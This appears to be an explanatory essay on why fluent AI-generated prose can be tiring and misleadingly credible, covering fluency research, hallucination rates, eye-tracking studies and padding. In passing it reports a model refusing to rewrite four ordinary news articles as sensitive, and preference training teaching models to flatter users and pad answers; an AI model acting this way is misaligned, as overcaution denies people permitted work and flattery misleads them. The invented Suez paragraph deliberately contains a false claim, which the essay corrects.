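# Why fluent AI-generated prose can be tiring to read and hard to trust, and how readers judge it

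## What readers mean by tiring, and why easy text seems true

Large language models are programs that write by predicting text one small piece at a time. Since the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, their output has spread into email, search results, schoolwork, news copy and company reports. Readers often complain that it is tiring to read and that it is hard to know when to believe it. Both complaints are related to the prose usually being grammatical, orderly and confident in tone, whether or not its claims are right.

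Most of the relevant research comes from psychology, some of it decades older than language models, and the rest comes from studies of how people use software. Who or what wrote a text and whether the text is correct are separate questions that are easy to confuse, and a reader can get either one right and the other wrong.

### Four complaints in one word

Take an invented paragraph, in the manner that many readers associate with AI:

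> The Suez Canal stands as one of the most remarkable engineering achievements of the modern era. Opened in 1869, it plays a vital role in connecting the Mediterranean Sea with the Red Sea, offering ships a shorter and more efficient route between Europe and Asia. Its carefully designed system of locks raises and lowers vessels between the two seas, ensuring smooth and reliable passage. More than just a waterway, the canal is a powerful reminder of how infrastructure can connect people, shape trade and transform the world.

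The date and geography are right, but the claim about locks is false. The Suez Canal runs at sea level and has no locks, unlike the Panama Canal.

Someone who calls this paragraph tiring might mean that its words take effort to read, as they do in a tax form or a page of Kant. That would be odd, since the words are common and the clauses come in the expected order, but researchers can test the claim by timing readers or tracking their eyes.

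More likely the reader means that the paragraph contains little information for its length. Its claims fit in 24 words: the Suez Canal opened in 1869; it joins the Mediterranean to the Red Sea, shortens the voyage between Europe and Asia, and has locks. The original takes 87. In the Reuters Institute's *How AI-generated prose diverges from human writing and why it matters*, Alex Mahadevan, who runs a media-literacy programme at the Poynter Institute, a journalism school, similarly calls AI text "a lot of words that don't say anything". One could test this by counting claims, or by cutting the text and checking whether readers lose anything.

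Mahadevan also objects to the sweeping, emotional statements that ChatGPT favours, such as that AI in journalism is not just a tool but a revolution. "More than just a waterway" is a similar phrase. It is harmless the first time, and a reader who has seen little AI text may even like it. The irritation comes from repetition, so an experiment that shows people a single passage can't measure it.

Checking the text also takes work. The sentence about locks has the same tone as the sentence about 1869, so a reader who doesn't already know the canal can't tell which one to look up, and has to check everything or nothing. In *Plausibility as Failure*, Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues (2025) had people evaluate answers from several anonymised chatbots over three rounds of increasingly demanding tasks, and describe a "verification burden" that wore on the evaluators. As the material grew denser, the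 evaluators relied more on surface cues and accepted well-formed wrong answers. Because the tasks and scoring forms changed between rounds, the study is better evidence that the burden exists than of how large it is.

These complaints need different evidence, and fixing one can make another worse. Cutting the padding from the Suez paragraph would put more claims in each line, so readers may spend longer on each word. Adding a source for each claim would make the paragraph easier to check but longer. A text can also be very easy to read word by word and still be tiresome in every other respect. That ease also affects what readers believe.

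### Ease as a cue to truth

Processing fluency is psychologists' term for how easy something feels to take in. People also call good writing fluent, but processing fluency is only the feeling of ease, which can have causes unrelated to a text's quality or truth. *Metacognitive experiences as information* (Schwarz, Jalbert and colleagues, 2021) lists several sources of ease, including the contrast between figure and background, readable handwriting and fonts, a clear recording, and a speaker's familiar accent.

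People nevertheless use the feeling to judge whether a claim is true. The truth effect is the tendency to judge statements as truer when they are easier to process, for instance because people have encountered them before.

Reber and Schwarz (1999), in *Effects of Perceptual Fluency on Judgments of Truth*, found that the colour of a statement's letters affected whether people judged it true, even though the colour had no bearing on the facts. In their study, 229 undergraduates judged statements such as "Osorno is in Chile" on a white screen. Of the 32 statements, 16 named well-known cities and 16 named obscure ones, half of them falsely placed. Some statements appeared in blue or red, which stand out strongly against white, and others in green, yellow or light blue, which are harder to make out. Participants judged the less visible statements true at about chance level, and the highly visible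 ones significantly more often. The effect was small, at d = 0.13, where d is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual judgments spread.

Repetition has a larger effect on how true a statement seems. In the first demonstration, in 1977, participants rated statements they had encountered in two earlier sessions as truer than new ones. In *The truth about the truth*, Dechêne, Stahl and colleagues (2010) reviewed the experiments that followed and distinguished two measures of the effect. The first compares a person's ratings of the same statement at the first and second encounter, and the second compares ratings of repeated and new statements. Ye, Attali and colleagues (2026) report in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect* that those 51 studies gave d = 0.39 on the first measure and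 0.53 on the second. Their review extends the count to 182 studies and 31,184 participants.

Ye and colleagues also found signs that small studies showing little or no effect were missing from the literature. After correcting for that, they estimated the effect at g = 0.37 (g is a measure similar to d). If ratings followed a bell curve, a repeated statement would outscore a new one in about 60 of 100 random pairings, compared with 50 if repetition had no effect. An effect this small will move few people from disbelief to conviction, but it could add up if it applied to every sentence a person reads. The effect was smaller for news headlines (0.17) than for ordinary trivia statements (0.41).

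These findings plausibly extend to a smooth paragraph from a chatbot, but that is an inference. The experiments varied ink colour or the number of exposures, mostly used single sentences, and did not compare polished with clumsy prose. Repetition may also do more than make a statement easier to read. Ye and colleagues discuss a rival account in which repetition strengthens the links between concepts in memory, and the resulting coherence makes the statement seem true. The colour experiment isolates ease better than the repetition experiments do, and its effect is about a third the size of theirs.

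People can still fall for a repeated falsehood when they know the facts. Psychologists long assumed that knowledge protected against this, until Fazio and colleagues tested the assumption in *Knowledge does not protect against illusory truth* (2015). One of their test statements was that a sari is the short plaid skirt worn by Scots. According to Pacific Standard's *The Persuasive Power of Repeated Falsehoods*, reading it once made participants more inclined to believe it later, even those who could correctly name the kilt when asked. A second experiment, in which 40 students answered "true" or "untrue", gave the same pattern.

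Udry and Barber (2024), in *The illusory truth effect*, likewise conclude that repetition raises belief in claims that contradict what people know. But repetition does not reliably make extremely implausible statements more believable, and in two experiments older adults, unlike young ones, showed the effect only where they lacked the relevant knowledge. The role of knowledge is still unsettled, and *Rethinking Knowledge's Impact on the Illusory Truth Effect* (2025) revisits Fazio and colleagues' model, in which ease of processing outweighs knowledge.

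The effect seems to depend on whether people use what they know. In the data that Ye and colleagues pooled, the effect was 0.47 for people who first read the statements passively. For people who had to judge whether each statement was true on first reading, it was 0.10, too small to distinguish from zero, although this protection appears to wear off after about two days. The student who knows what a kilt is can miss the error in the sari sentence because nothing in the task prompts them to use that knowledge. Smooth prose gives readers few reasons to stop, so they might miss errors there in a similar way.

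### When ease is worth trusting

Readers are sensible to treat ease as a sign of truth wherever easy things tend to be true, and often they do. A claim may feel familiar because many independent people have made it. Polish was also once imperfect evidence of a writer's competence, because articulate prose took education and editorial work. *Beyond "Made with AI"* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) explains this with the theory of costly signals, which holds that a signal deserves trust only when it is hard to fake. A language model can now produce the same polish with almost no effort, whether or not the person using it knows the subject.

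The odds that a polished text is sound are the odds for any text, multiplied by the share of sound texts that are polished and divided by the share of unsound texts that are. Suppose that in some field 80% of sound reports and 40% of unsound ones used to read well. Polish then doubled the odds, turning even odds into two to one. If everyone now runs their drafts through a model and 98% of both groups read well, polish leaves the odds unchanged and is no longer evidence of soundness, even though neither the prose nor the reader's habit has become worse. Tom Juzek, a linguist at Florida State University, told the Reuters Institute that people had always been too quick to link quality of form with quality of content, and that ChatGPT broke the link.

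Readers may be able to unlearn, to some extent, the habit of taking easy text as true. Silva, Garcia-Marques and Mello (2016), in *The differential effects of fluency due to repetition*, taught people to associate ease with falseness. This was harder to teach when the ease came from repetition than when it came from colour contrast. The researchers also had to make the easy statements false in a laboratory, and someone who reads the Suez paragraph and moves on gets no such training.

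### How a model comes to write smoothly

A language model takes the text so far, including the user's question, and computes a probability for every possible next token, which is a word or part of one. It picks one of the likelier tokens, adds it to the text, and repeats the process, so an answer of several hundred words takes at least several hundred rounds.

The model gets its probabilities from training on a great mass of writing, where it repeatedly predicts the next token and adjusts its internal numbers when the real one was a surprise. That can be stated exactly. The surprisal of a word is the negative logarithm of its probability given the words before it:

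surprisal(word) = −log₂ P(word | preceding words)

A word with a probability of one half has a surprisal of 1 bit, and one with a probability of one in a million has about 20 bits. This first stage of training lowers the average surprisal of real text as far as possible.

When the model reaches "Its carefully designed system of" in the Suez paragraph, it might give "locks" a probability of one in four, or 2 bits, because writing about canals often mentions locks. (The figure is made up, but "locks" should be fairly likely.) The model calculates this probability only from text about canals. Oliveira and colleagues say that training of this kind rewards coherence and plausibility over factual accuracy. Models are still often right, because people write down many true things many times, so plausible text is often accurate too. Plausibility and accuracy diverge where the facts are rare, recent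 or easily confused with a better-known case.

The prose stays fluent at those points because every sentence in the training text teaches a model grammar and how an encyclopaedia entry sounds, while the birth year of a minor engineer may appear only twice. A model asked for that year may spread its probability thinly over a decade, which fairly reflects how little evidence the training text contained. It then picks one year and writes "She was born in 1847", exactly as it would if it had put 99% on that date, so the sentence doesn't show the uncertainty. A false or unsupported statement that a model presents as fact in this way is called a hallucination.

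Developers then train the model further on people's preferences. In this preference training, a person repeatedly sees two answers to the same request and picks the better one. The usual method fits a second program, a reward model, to those choices. It gives each answer a score r so that the probability of people preferring answer A to answer B is 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)), and the language model then learns to write answers that score highly. This does much to make models helpful and civil. It can also favour accuracy, but only to the extent that raters notice errors, and a rater who doesn't know that the Suez Canal has no locks has no reason to mark down an answer that mentions them. Raters can always see an answer's wording and its length, which this training tends to increase. Juzek and Zina Ward recruited raters to imitate the process and found that they preferred texts containing typical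 AI vocabulary. According to Zhang and colleagues, preference training can also teach a model to agree with the user even when this makes its answers less accurate.

Developers can also train models to guess less by rewarding answers such as "I don't know," and many current systems search the web or work through a problem before they answer. These steps can make the content more accurate, but the model still generates the final text in the same way, and nothing in that process makes the sentences less fluent when the content is wrong.

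### How often current models guess

Better models have not made the problem go away. A benchmark from a commercial testing firm, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, asks models for facts in fields such as law, health, business and software engineering, and lets them decline to answer. It has 3,000 questions, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, and each calls for an open answer, with no options to choose from. The firm reports a "hallucination rate", which it defines as

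incorrect answers / (incorrect + partial + not attempted)

The rate is the share of questions to which the model gave a wrong answer, counting only the questions it did not answer correctly. It is easy to misread as the share of all answers that are wrong. The figures below come from two of the firm's reports, *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) and *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026).

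| Model and setting | Reported | Wrong answers as a share of questions not answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (maximum effort) | November 2026 | 59% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol (maximum effort) | November 2026 | 55% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (maximum effort) | October 2026 | 50% |
| GPT-6 Astra (maximum effort) | October 2026 | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (high effort) | October 2026 | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (high effort) | October 2026 | 4% |

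Gemini 4 Carbon answered 58% of the questions correctly. Its 11% rate applies to the remaining 42%, so it answered about 5% of all questions wrongly. The firm also publishes a net score, which appears to be the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 48, which together with its 50% rate implies about 65% correct and 17% wrong. So Opus 5.5 answered more questions correctly than Carbon but also gave between three and four times as many wrong answers. Leaving partial answers aside, roughly one in five of the answers it gave was wrong, against one in fourteen for Carbon.

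The spread from 4% to 59% suggests that guessing depends a good deal on how developers train and set up their models. The trend is mixed. On an earlier version of the test, the rate fell from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra (Artificial Analysis, 2026). Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, guessed more often. Artificial Analysis removed questions that models had come to answer too easily, so everyday requests should produce fewer errors than the test does. The benchmark also measures only whether answers are right, not how the wrong ones were worded or whether a reader would have caught them.

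## Is AI-generated text harder to read? Evidence from eye movements and reading times

If AI prose is tiring because its words take effort to read, that effort should show in readers' eye movements. Psychologists have studied reading this way for decades, and in the past few years several groups have recorded the eye movements of people reading AI text. The differences they report are mostly small, and the studies disagree about their direction.

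### What eye movements indicate

When people read, their eyes rest on a word for roughly a fifth to a quarter of a second, then jump to another spot, taking in almost nothing during the jump. Psychologists call the rests fixations and the jumps saccades. A long fixation usually means that the reader is finding a word hard to process. Harder text also produces shorter saccades and more backward ones, which return the eyes to earlier words. The total reading time for a word is the combined length of all fixations on it, including those from later visits. The sum of these times over all the words is close to how long the text takes to read.

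Pupil size is an ambiguous measure of reading effort because pupils widen both when people think harder and when they are interested. In *Towards Gaze-Informed AI Disclosure Interfaces*, Prajod, Cools and colleagues (2026) tracked people reading news that ChatGPT had edited or partly written. The readers rated political articles as more demanding than lifestyle ones, yet their pupils were about the same size for both. Some readers were curious about unfamiliar lifestyle topics, which may have widened their pupils as much as the harder political articles did. Rereading is also ambiguous, because people may reread a sentence out of confusion or interest.

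None of these is a direct measure of fatigue. Fatigue is a change in the reader after sustained effort, whereas a fixation reflects the effort of processing a single word. A reader may go slowly through a page of a good physics textbook and stay alert, yet get sleepy reading a stack of easy expense reports. To detect fatigue, researchers would have to compare the same readers early and late in a long stretch of reading. Questionnaires come a little closer, since readers can report their effort and frustration directly. Prajod and colleagues had readers do this after every article, but the articles were only 250 to 300 words long.

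### A predicted difference of 3.5 milliseconds

In *The Cognitive Cost of LLM Writing*, Cekini, Biondi and colleagues (2026) compared 496 news articles with rewrites of them by GPT-5.6 Terra, an OpenAI model. They trained a program to predict how long people would look at each word, and ran it on both versions instead of tracking readers' eyes.

The program starts from RoBERTa, an existing language model that represents each word as a list of numbers reflecting the word and its context. An added component turns those numbers into a time in milliseconds. The training data came from recordings of people reading Guardian articles, an Agatha Christie novel and short encyclopaedic texts, about 79,000 words in all. For word j of text i, the program learned to predict the average time that readers spent on it:

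r_ij = (1 / P_i) × Σ_p t_ijp

Here t_ijp is the total time that reader p spent looking at the word, and P_i is the number of people who read the text.

Cekini and colleagues then tested the program on recordings they had not used to train it. For each text, they compared the predicted and actual average time per word. The predictions were typically off by 15.0 ms on other Guardian articles, where the actual average was 193 ms, and by 16.1 ms on a separate collection of short passages, where it was 200 ms. Both errors are about 8%.

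For the comparison, the researchers took ten articles by each of 50 authors and asked GPT-5.6 Terra to rewrite each one in its own words. They told it to cover the same facts and attributed statements, add nothing from outside, and leave out nothing of substance. The model refused to rewrite four articles because it identified their content as sensitive. The table gives the averages for the rest. Its last column is the average of the percentage changes within each pair of original and rewrite.

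| Measure | Human original | GPT-5.6 Terra rewrite | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted reading time per word | 229.9 ms | 233.4 ms | +1.6% |
| Length in words | 511 | 496 | −2.7% |
| Predicted reading time for the article | 117.1 s | 115.6 s | −1.2% |
| Characters per word | 4.95 | 5.25 | +6.1% |
| Average word frequency, per 1,000 words of English | 7.3 | 6.7 | −7.6% |
| Average surprisal | 2.95 | 2.76 | −6.5% |
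| Variety of vocabulary (an index called MTLD) | 103 | 135 | +31.8% |

The program predicts that readers will spend slightly longer on each word of the rewrite but finish the article a second and a half sooner, because it has fewer words. Cekini and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between conciseness and effort per word. But the rewrites have slightly more characters. Multiplying the average number of words by their average length gives about 2,530 characters for the originals and 2,605 for the rewrites, or 3% more. The predicted reading time per character is about 4% shorter for the rewrites, so some of the extra time per word is due to the words being longer.

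### Why long words slow readers down and predictable ones don't

Readers are more likely to fixate twice on a long word, and they take longer to recognise a rare word because they have met it less often. Language models seem to favour both kinds of word. *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* (Miletić and Falk, 2026) compared computational linguistics papers from before and after the release of ChatGPT. After the release, "utilize" became more common relative to "use", "subsequently" relative to "then", and "comprehensive" relative to "good". Texts revised by a model also contained longer and more complex words.

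Predictability, by contrast, speeds reading, because readers anticipate likely words and have already done part of the work of recognising them and fitting them into the sentence. Reading time rises roughly in proportion to surprisal, so each halving of a word's probability adds about the same delay. The rewrites could contain rarer words and still be more predictable because a word that is uncommon overall can be likely in its context. In the Suez paragraph, "era" is not an especially common word, but few others are likely after "one of the most remarkable engineering achievements of the modern".

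In the rewrites, longer and rarer words added more to the predicted reading time per word than greater predictability saved. Across the 496 pairs, the change in predicted time per word followed the change in word length most closely, with a rank correlation of 0.59 (1 would mean that the two always rose and fell in the same order). The correlation was 0.44 with surprisal and −0.41 with word frequency. The rewrites that cut the most words also tended to show the largest increases in time per word. These correlations partly reflect the program's training. It was trained on recordings in which people took longer to read long words, so it will predict longer times for long words in any text, whether or not people read AI text the same way.

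### How much weight the prediction can bear

The 3.5 ms difference is less than a quarter of the program's typical error for a single text, so the program can't reliably predict which version of any one article people would read faster.

The average over 496 pairs is much more precise. If the program's errors are random, they largely cancel out. Pairing helps further because the original and the rewrite share their topic, names and facts, so the program's errors on the two versions will often be in the same direction and partly cancel in the comparison. The change in time per word had a standard deviation of 2.9 percentage points across pairs. Dividing that by the square root of 496 gives an uncertainty of about 0.13 points around the average increase of 1.6%, so the difference in the predictions isn't due to chance. However, if the changes follow a bell curve, about three in ten rewrites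 have a lower predicted time per word than their originals.

But averaging can't remove an error that always goes in the same direction. The program learned only from human writing. Suppose it overestimates the time people spend on long words in smooth, predictable AI sentences by 2%, enough to raise the average for a whole article by 1.6%. It would then make the same mistake in nearly every pair, and the whole difference would be an artefact. Cekini and colleagues acknowledge that studies with human readers are needed to establish whether the effect is real. Bolliger, Haller and colleagues (2024) have already tracked the eyes of 107 native English speakers as they read texts by three language models, in *EMTeC*. Comparing the program's predictions for those texts with the recorded reading times would provide a partial check, by showing whether it consistently over- or underestimates reading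 times for machine writing.

### Recordings of people reading AI text

*RtR-AI* (2025), a Danish study, is the most direct eye-tracking comparison of human and AI writing. It recorded the eye movements of 13 people as they read passages by human authors and by a language model. The abstract reports significant differences in fixations between the two but doesn't give their direction, and people describe the result in opposite ways.

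Brown (2025) interviewed the researchers for *Do not assume that text generated by artificial intelligence is interchangeable* and gives a fuller account, although she puts the number of readers at 12. The team had Microsoft's Copilot write 600-word passages in the styles of Hans Christian Andersen, Karen Blixen and Søren Kierkegaard, whom they chose as easy, medium and difficult authors. They tried about 60 versions of the prompt, and a Cambridge professor of English literature advised them on which came closest to the originals. Each participant read six short texts, some original and some imitation, and answered comprehension questions.

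According to Brown, readers' fixations were shorter and more frequent on the AI versions, a pattern the researchers associate with skimming and lower effort. But pupils were slightly larger for the imitations of Andersen and Blixen than for the originals, which could reflect either greater effort or greater interest. Prajod and colleagues describe what is probably the same study as finding longer fixations on AI text, and therefore greater difficulty. Brown's account is more reliable on the direction of the difference because it comes from the people who ran the experiment and includes their explanation of the result. Still, with only about a dozen readers and two measures that point in different directions, the study is weak evidence that AI text is either easier or harder to read.

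The Danish result need not contradict the prediction by Cekini and colleagues. A reader who makes more and shorter fixations may spend the same total time on a word, or even more. The AI texts also differed from the originals in opposite ways. Copilot's imitations of Kierkegaard had shorter sentences and fewer long words, while GPT-5.6 Terra's news rewrites had longer words. A model asked to write simply will usually do so, and *Controlling Reading Ease with Gaze-Guided Text Generation* (2026) uses eye-tracking data to control how easy a model's text is to read. So AI text has no fixed level of difficulty, and the result of each comparison depends heavily on what the researchers asked the model to write and which human text they compared it with.

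Prajod and colleagues mainly studied labels that disclose the use of AI, but their participants first read four unlabelled articles without knowing that AI was involved. ChatGPT had made only small edits to some of these articles and had written new versions of others from a news source. The newly written articles were harder according to a standard readability formula, but readers rated the two kinds almost equally demanding (9.5 for the new articles and 8.9 for the edited ones, on a scale with a maximum of 30) and spent about 3% less time looking at the new ones. Topic made a much larger difference. Political articles scored 10.4 and lifestyle articles 8.0, and readers looked at the political ones for 26% longer. The study had 34 participants from one research campus and no purely human version, so AI wording may still make reading slightly harder, but any such effect would be hard to notice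 next to the ordinary difference between a story about politics and one about leisure.

Other physiological studies do find that people respond differently to AI text. Sun, Ma and Wei (2025) recorded eye movements and bodily signals while people read health information, then trained a program to tell from the recordings whether a language model or a human had written each text. The program was right 65% of the time, whereas guessing would be right 50% of the time if both sources were equally common. This is evidence that people read the two somewhat differently, but it doesn't show that AI text takes more effort to read, because the program could use any consistent difference in the recordings.

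The University of Barcelona's *AI-generated news consumption* measured skin conductance, which rises with emotional and attentional arousal, in 46 students. The students responded significantly more strongly to AI-generated news than to traditional journalism. If the result is reliable, it is evidence against the idea that AI prose is tiring because it is dull, at least within a single session. But the difference could also come from the particular stories, since a more dramatic article will raise arousal whoever wrote it.

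Prajod and colleagues write that earlier studies generally find a higher cognitive load for AI-generated news than for human writing. This summary is stronger than the evidence behind it. Of the three studies they cite, one is probably the Danish experiment, whose researchers describe lower effort for AI text on most measures, and another is about emotional responses.

### Readers may look longer at text they prefer

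Even if people do spend more effort reading AI text, they don't necessarily dislike it. In *Eye Movement Features Can Predict Human Preferences on Machine-Generated Texts* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2026), 38 students read pairs of answers by language models and rated which they preferred. The texts averaged 65 words and came from older models such as GPT-3.5 and LLaMA-13B. The main analysis tested whether the students' eye movements predicted the preferences that other people had recorded for the same texts in MT-Bench, a public collection of rated chatbot answers. The students' own choices matched those preferences 80% of the time.

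Texts tended to get higher ratings when readers made more backward saccades or dwelt on them longer relative to screen area. Longer total fixation time went with lower ratings. He and colleagues had predicted that people would read better text faster, but the dwell-time result contradicts this, though they count it as support for their hypothesis. They attribute it to people engaging more deeply with good writing and going back over it.

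The associations are weak: the three eye measures together accounted for about 10% of the variation in ratings, and total fixation time alone for just over 1%. The researchers also counted backward saccades per text rather than per word, so longer answers could have higher counts just because they give readers more to go back to. Since there were no human-written texts, the study can't show whether people reread AI prose more or less than human prose. Still, the results make it risky to treat every extra look as a sign of difficulty. A reader who never goes back over a paragraph may have found it easy, or may have found nothing in it worth rereading.

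He and colleagues also found that texts with higher total surprisal received higher ratings, which could mean that readers preferred less predictable answers. But total surprisal also grows with length, so the result may partly reflect a preference for longer answers. If readers do prefer less predictable wording, the predictability that makes AI text quick to read could also make it less appealing.

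### What readers say when asked

When asked directly, people usually rate AI text as easier to read. In *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts* (2025), participants compared pairs of texts, one by a person and one by a model, and picked the human text as more readable only about 30% of the time. In *Accepted with Minor Revisions* (2025), people editing scientific abstracts gave the AI-generated ones an average readability score of 73.0, against 67.9 for human-written ones. The gap is about a quarter of a standard deviation, so the ratings overlapped a great deal. Participants with doctorates nevertheless made substantially more edits to the AI abstracts.

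Miletić and Falk found a similar split. They took passages from papers published in 2022, mostly from the introductions, and asked GPT-3.5 to improve them, using prompts researchers commonly use, such as a request to polish the text. Twenty researchers in the field then compared the originals with the revised versions. Each researcher judged 20 of the 200 pairs, and each pair was judged by two people.

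The judges preferred the revised version most strongly for clarity (d = 0.38), followed by excitement (0.26). They also leaned towards it on authenticity (0.12), but the difference for trustworthiness (0.10) was not quite statistically significant. The averages don't show how much judges disagreed on authenticity and trustworthiness, where some clearly favoured the human versions and others strongly preferred the AI ones. The advantage in clarity is less surprising given that many of the prompts had asked for it.

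Afterwards Miletić and Falk interviewed five of the 20 experts, who expressed generally negative attitudes towards AI writing even though the ratings as a whole favoured it. These results don't necessarily conflict. The five may not be typical of the group, and they said most of the ratings were difficult to give. People can also object to writing with AI without finding a particular passage worse, especially if they aren't sure which passage is AI-generated.

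Before the study, the researchers also removed pairs with obvious traces of AI or telltale formatting. This made the comparison of wording fairer, but it may have removed some of what readers complain about. GPT-3.5 is also an old model. Its revisions used a less varied vocabulary than the originals, whereas GPT-5.6 Terra's news rewrites used a more varied one, so findings about one model's style may not apply to another.

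### Does effort per word explain the complaint?

AI-generated text is probably not harder to read. If the prediction by Cekini and colleagues is exactly right, someone who reads 10,000 words of AI text a day spends about 35 seconds longer than they would on the same amount of human-written text. Few people would notice that difference. The Danish recordings mostly suggest that AI text takes less effort to read, and people who compare the two side by side tend to call the AI version easier.

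AI text might still become tiring with exposure, even though each page is easy, if a small extra effort builds up in ways that reading times don't capture. None of these studies follows readers through a working day or over several weeks. Prajod and colleagues' experiment took about an hour, including interviews, and each person read only 12 short articles. A proper test would randomly assign people to read AI-written or human-written versions of the same material for several hours a day over some weeks. It would measure their attention, comprehension and willingness to continue at the start and end of each day.

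These experiments also leave out much of the work people do with AI text outside the laboratory, such as checking its claims. The participants read a passage and at most answered questions about it or rated it. Nothing depended on whether the claims were true, so they had no reason to look anything up. An eye tracker would record only a brief fixation on "locks" in the Suez paragraph, even if a careful reader later spent a long time checking the claim.

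The comparison by Cekini and colleagues also can't show how readers respond to padding, because they told the model to keep to the facts of an existing article. People who ask a chatbot a question seldom give it such strict instructions, and its answer can be any length.

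## Many words, little information: padding and where it comes from

Padding takes up readers' time even when every word is easy. Cekini and colleagues' program predicted a reading time of 233 ms per word for AI-written news. At that rate, the 87-word Suez paragraph takes about 20 seconds to read, and the 24-word version takes less than 6. Simple wording can't make up the difference, because readers would have to read the long version more than three and a half times as fast to finish it in the same time.

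Readers who skim still have to glance at a phrase to tell whether it is empty. In the Suez paragraph, the false claim about locks comes between "carefully designed" and "smooth and reliable passage", so a reader who skims past those phrases may miss the error.

Words are padding when the reader would lose nothing without them. An example or a reminder of what a term means makes a text longer, but a newcomer may need it, so the same passage can be padded for an engineer and not for a schoolchild.

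### Two measures of information density

Information density is the amount of substance in a text relative to its length. Shaib, Chakrabarty and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI "Slop" in Text*, measure it in two ways. The first uses token entropy, which is the surprisal a language model expects, on average, from the next token:

H = −Σ p(w) × log₂ p(w)

The sum runs over every possible next token w. If the model gives one token a probability of a half and two others a quarter each, the entropy is 1.5 bits. If it gives one token a probability of one, the entropy is zero. Shaib and colleagues calculate the entropy with GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, and average it over the whole text.

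They treat high average entropy as a sign of low information density. Low entropy seems at least as natural a sign, since a stock phrase that a model can complete with near certainty tells the reader little. Perhaps vague writing has higher entropy because it leaves more open about what comes next. Entropy measures predictability rather than usefulness, so a made-up birth year can score as high as a real one.

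The second measure, idea density, counts the verbs, adjectives, adverbs, prepositions and conjunctions in a text and divides by the total number of words. (The full method adjusts the count for certain sequences of words.) Take this invented sentence:

> The closure of the café was the result of an increase in the level of its rent.

It has 17 words, of which five count as ideas: "was" and four prepositions. That gives 5/17, or 0.29. The shorter equivalent, "The café closed because its rent rose", has three ideas in seven words, or 0.43. So far the measure works. But padding can also consist of adjectives and adverbs:

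> The beloved and iconic café sadly closed because its already high rent rose sharply and relentlessly.

Here 12 of the 16 words count, which gives a density of 0.75, the highest of the three. Padding also raises the score in one of Shaib and colleagues' examples of wordiness, a 36-word sentence about a barista's drink that they would cut to "I enjoyed the coffee". By the simple count, the long version scores above 0.4 and the short one 0.25. Idea density detects padding made of abstract nouns but counts decoration as content.

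### What editors call slop

People use the word "slop" for text that they find generic, padded or low in value and associate with AI, whoever wrote it. Shaib and colleagues asked 19 people in fields such as language technology, writing, linguistics and philosophy to define it. They mentioned irrelevance most often (nine people), followed by false claims and repetition (seven each). Five mentioned low information density.

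The researchers sorted the answers into three themes: information utility, information quality and style quality. They then hired professional copy-editors to look for the faults. Three editors with 15 to 30 years' experience did the main round. The editors read news articles, some by journalists and some by models, and models' short answers to search queries. They said whether each text was slop, then highlighted the bad passages and labelled their faults. All three read the same 45 articles and 10 answers so the researchers could compare their judgments.

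The last column of the table shows how well the editors agreed on whether a text had each fault. It uses a statistic called AC1, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect.

| Theme | Quality | Typical fault | Agreement (AC1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information utility | Density | Many words, little content | 0.55 |
| Information utility | Relevance | Does not address the question or topic | 0.24 |
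| Information quality | Factuality | False or misleading claims | 0.75 |
| Information quality | Bias | One-sided, or detached where a point of view is needed | 0.73 |
| Style quality | Structure | Repetition and formula | 0.15 |
| Style quality | Coherence | Sentences or paragraphs that don't connect | 0.51 |
| Style quality | Tone | Unnatural, wordy or wrong for the occasion | 0.24 |

The editors often highlighted the same passages. The overlap between two editors ranged from 0.64 to 0.80, depending on the pair, where 1 would mean they highlighted exactly the same text. These figures somewhat overstate the agreement, because text that neither editor marked counts as perfect agreement. The two editors who marked the least had the highest overlap.

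They hardly agreed at all on which whole texts were slop. Shaib and colleagues report this as Cohen's kappa, another statistic that corrects for chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

On average, the editors called 36% of texts slop. Two people who each labeled 36% of texts slop at random would agree 54% of the time. The three pairs of editors had kappas of −0.12, 0.01 and 0.11, or roughly 48%, 54% and 59% agreement. On news alone, one pair had a kappa of 0.29.

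The editors could see many of the same faults and still disagree about whether the text was slop. One editor may forgive three weak sentences in a useful article when another doesn't. They probably disagreed more because they gave their verdict on a first reading and only then looked for faults. For anyone who wants to improve a text, a highlighted sentence is much more useful than the verdict "this is slop", which is weak evidence because another competent reader could easily say the opposite.

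Still, texts with more highlighted passages were more likely to be called slop, with a correlation of 0.70 for news and 0.51 for the short answers. Across all the material, each of the seven faults made that label more likely, and irrelevance, low density and poor tone had the largest effects. Factual errors and bad structure were the best predictors in the short answers. Density, relevance, coherence, tone and bias all predicted the verdict on news articles, but factual errors did not reliably predict it, so an editor who calls a news article slop may be saying very little about whether it is true.

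Language models did poorly at the same job. Given the editors' guide, GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3 and o3-mini called between 3% and 8% of texts slop, and their agreement with the editors was close to zero. The editors barely agreed with each other, so this result counts less against the models. The highlighting is a fairer test, and GPT-5 failed that too. Editors had highlighted only about 15% of the text it picked out, and it missed nearly 90% of what they had highlighted. A much smaller model that the researchers trained for the task did about twice as well. These were 2025 models, and later ones may be better at it.

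### How preference training can reward padding

Models pick up some padding from human writing. Preference training can then add more, even if nobody involved likes it.

Padding starts with what appeals to raters, the people who compare answers for training. A longer answer is more likely to contain whatever the rater was hoping for. A list looks organised, and technical terms sound expert. Vagueness is safe because a rater who could catch a false claim about locks has nothing to catch in "one of the most remarkable engineering achievements". *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) examined 2,500 comparisons from a widely used training set. When only one of the two answers was formatted as a list, people chose it 65.5% of the time, and when only one contained jargon, they chose it 54.4% of the time.

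The reward model turns these preferences into points, with the gap between two scores equal to the logarithm of the odds that people prefer one answer to the other. If the list were the only difference, a 65.5% preference would add ln(0.655/0.345) = 0.64 points, and the jargon would add 0.18. The reward model adds these points to the score for substance, so an answer that is worse by 0.4 points but has a list would still come out 0.24 ahead. In real data, the answers with lists may also have been better in other ways, but the reward model can't easily separate the list from the quality that tends to come with it.

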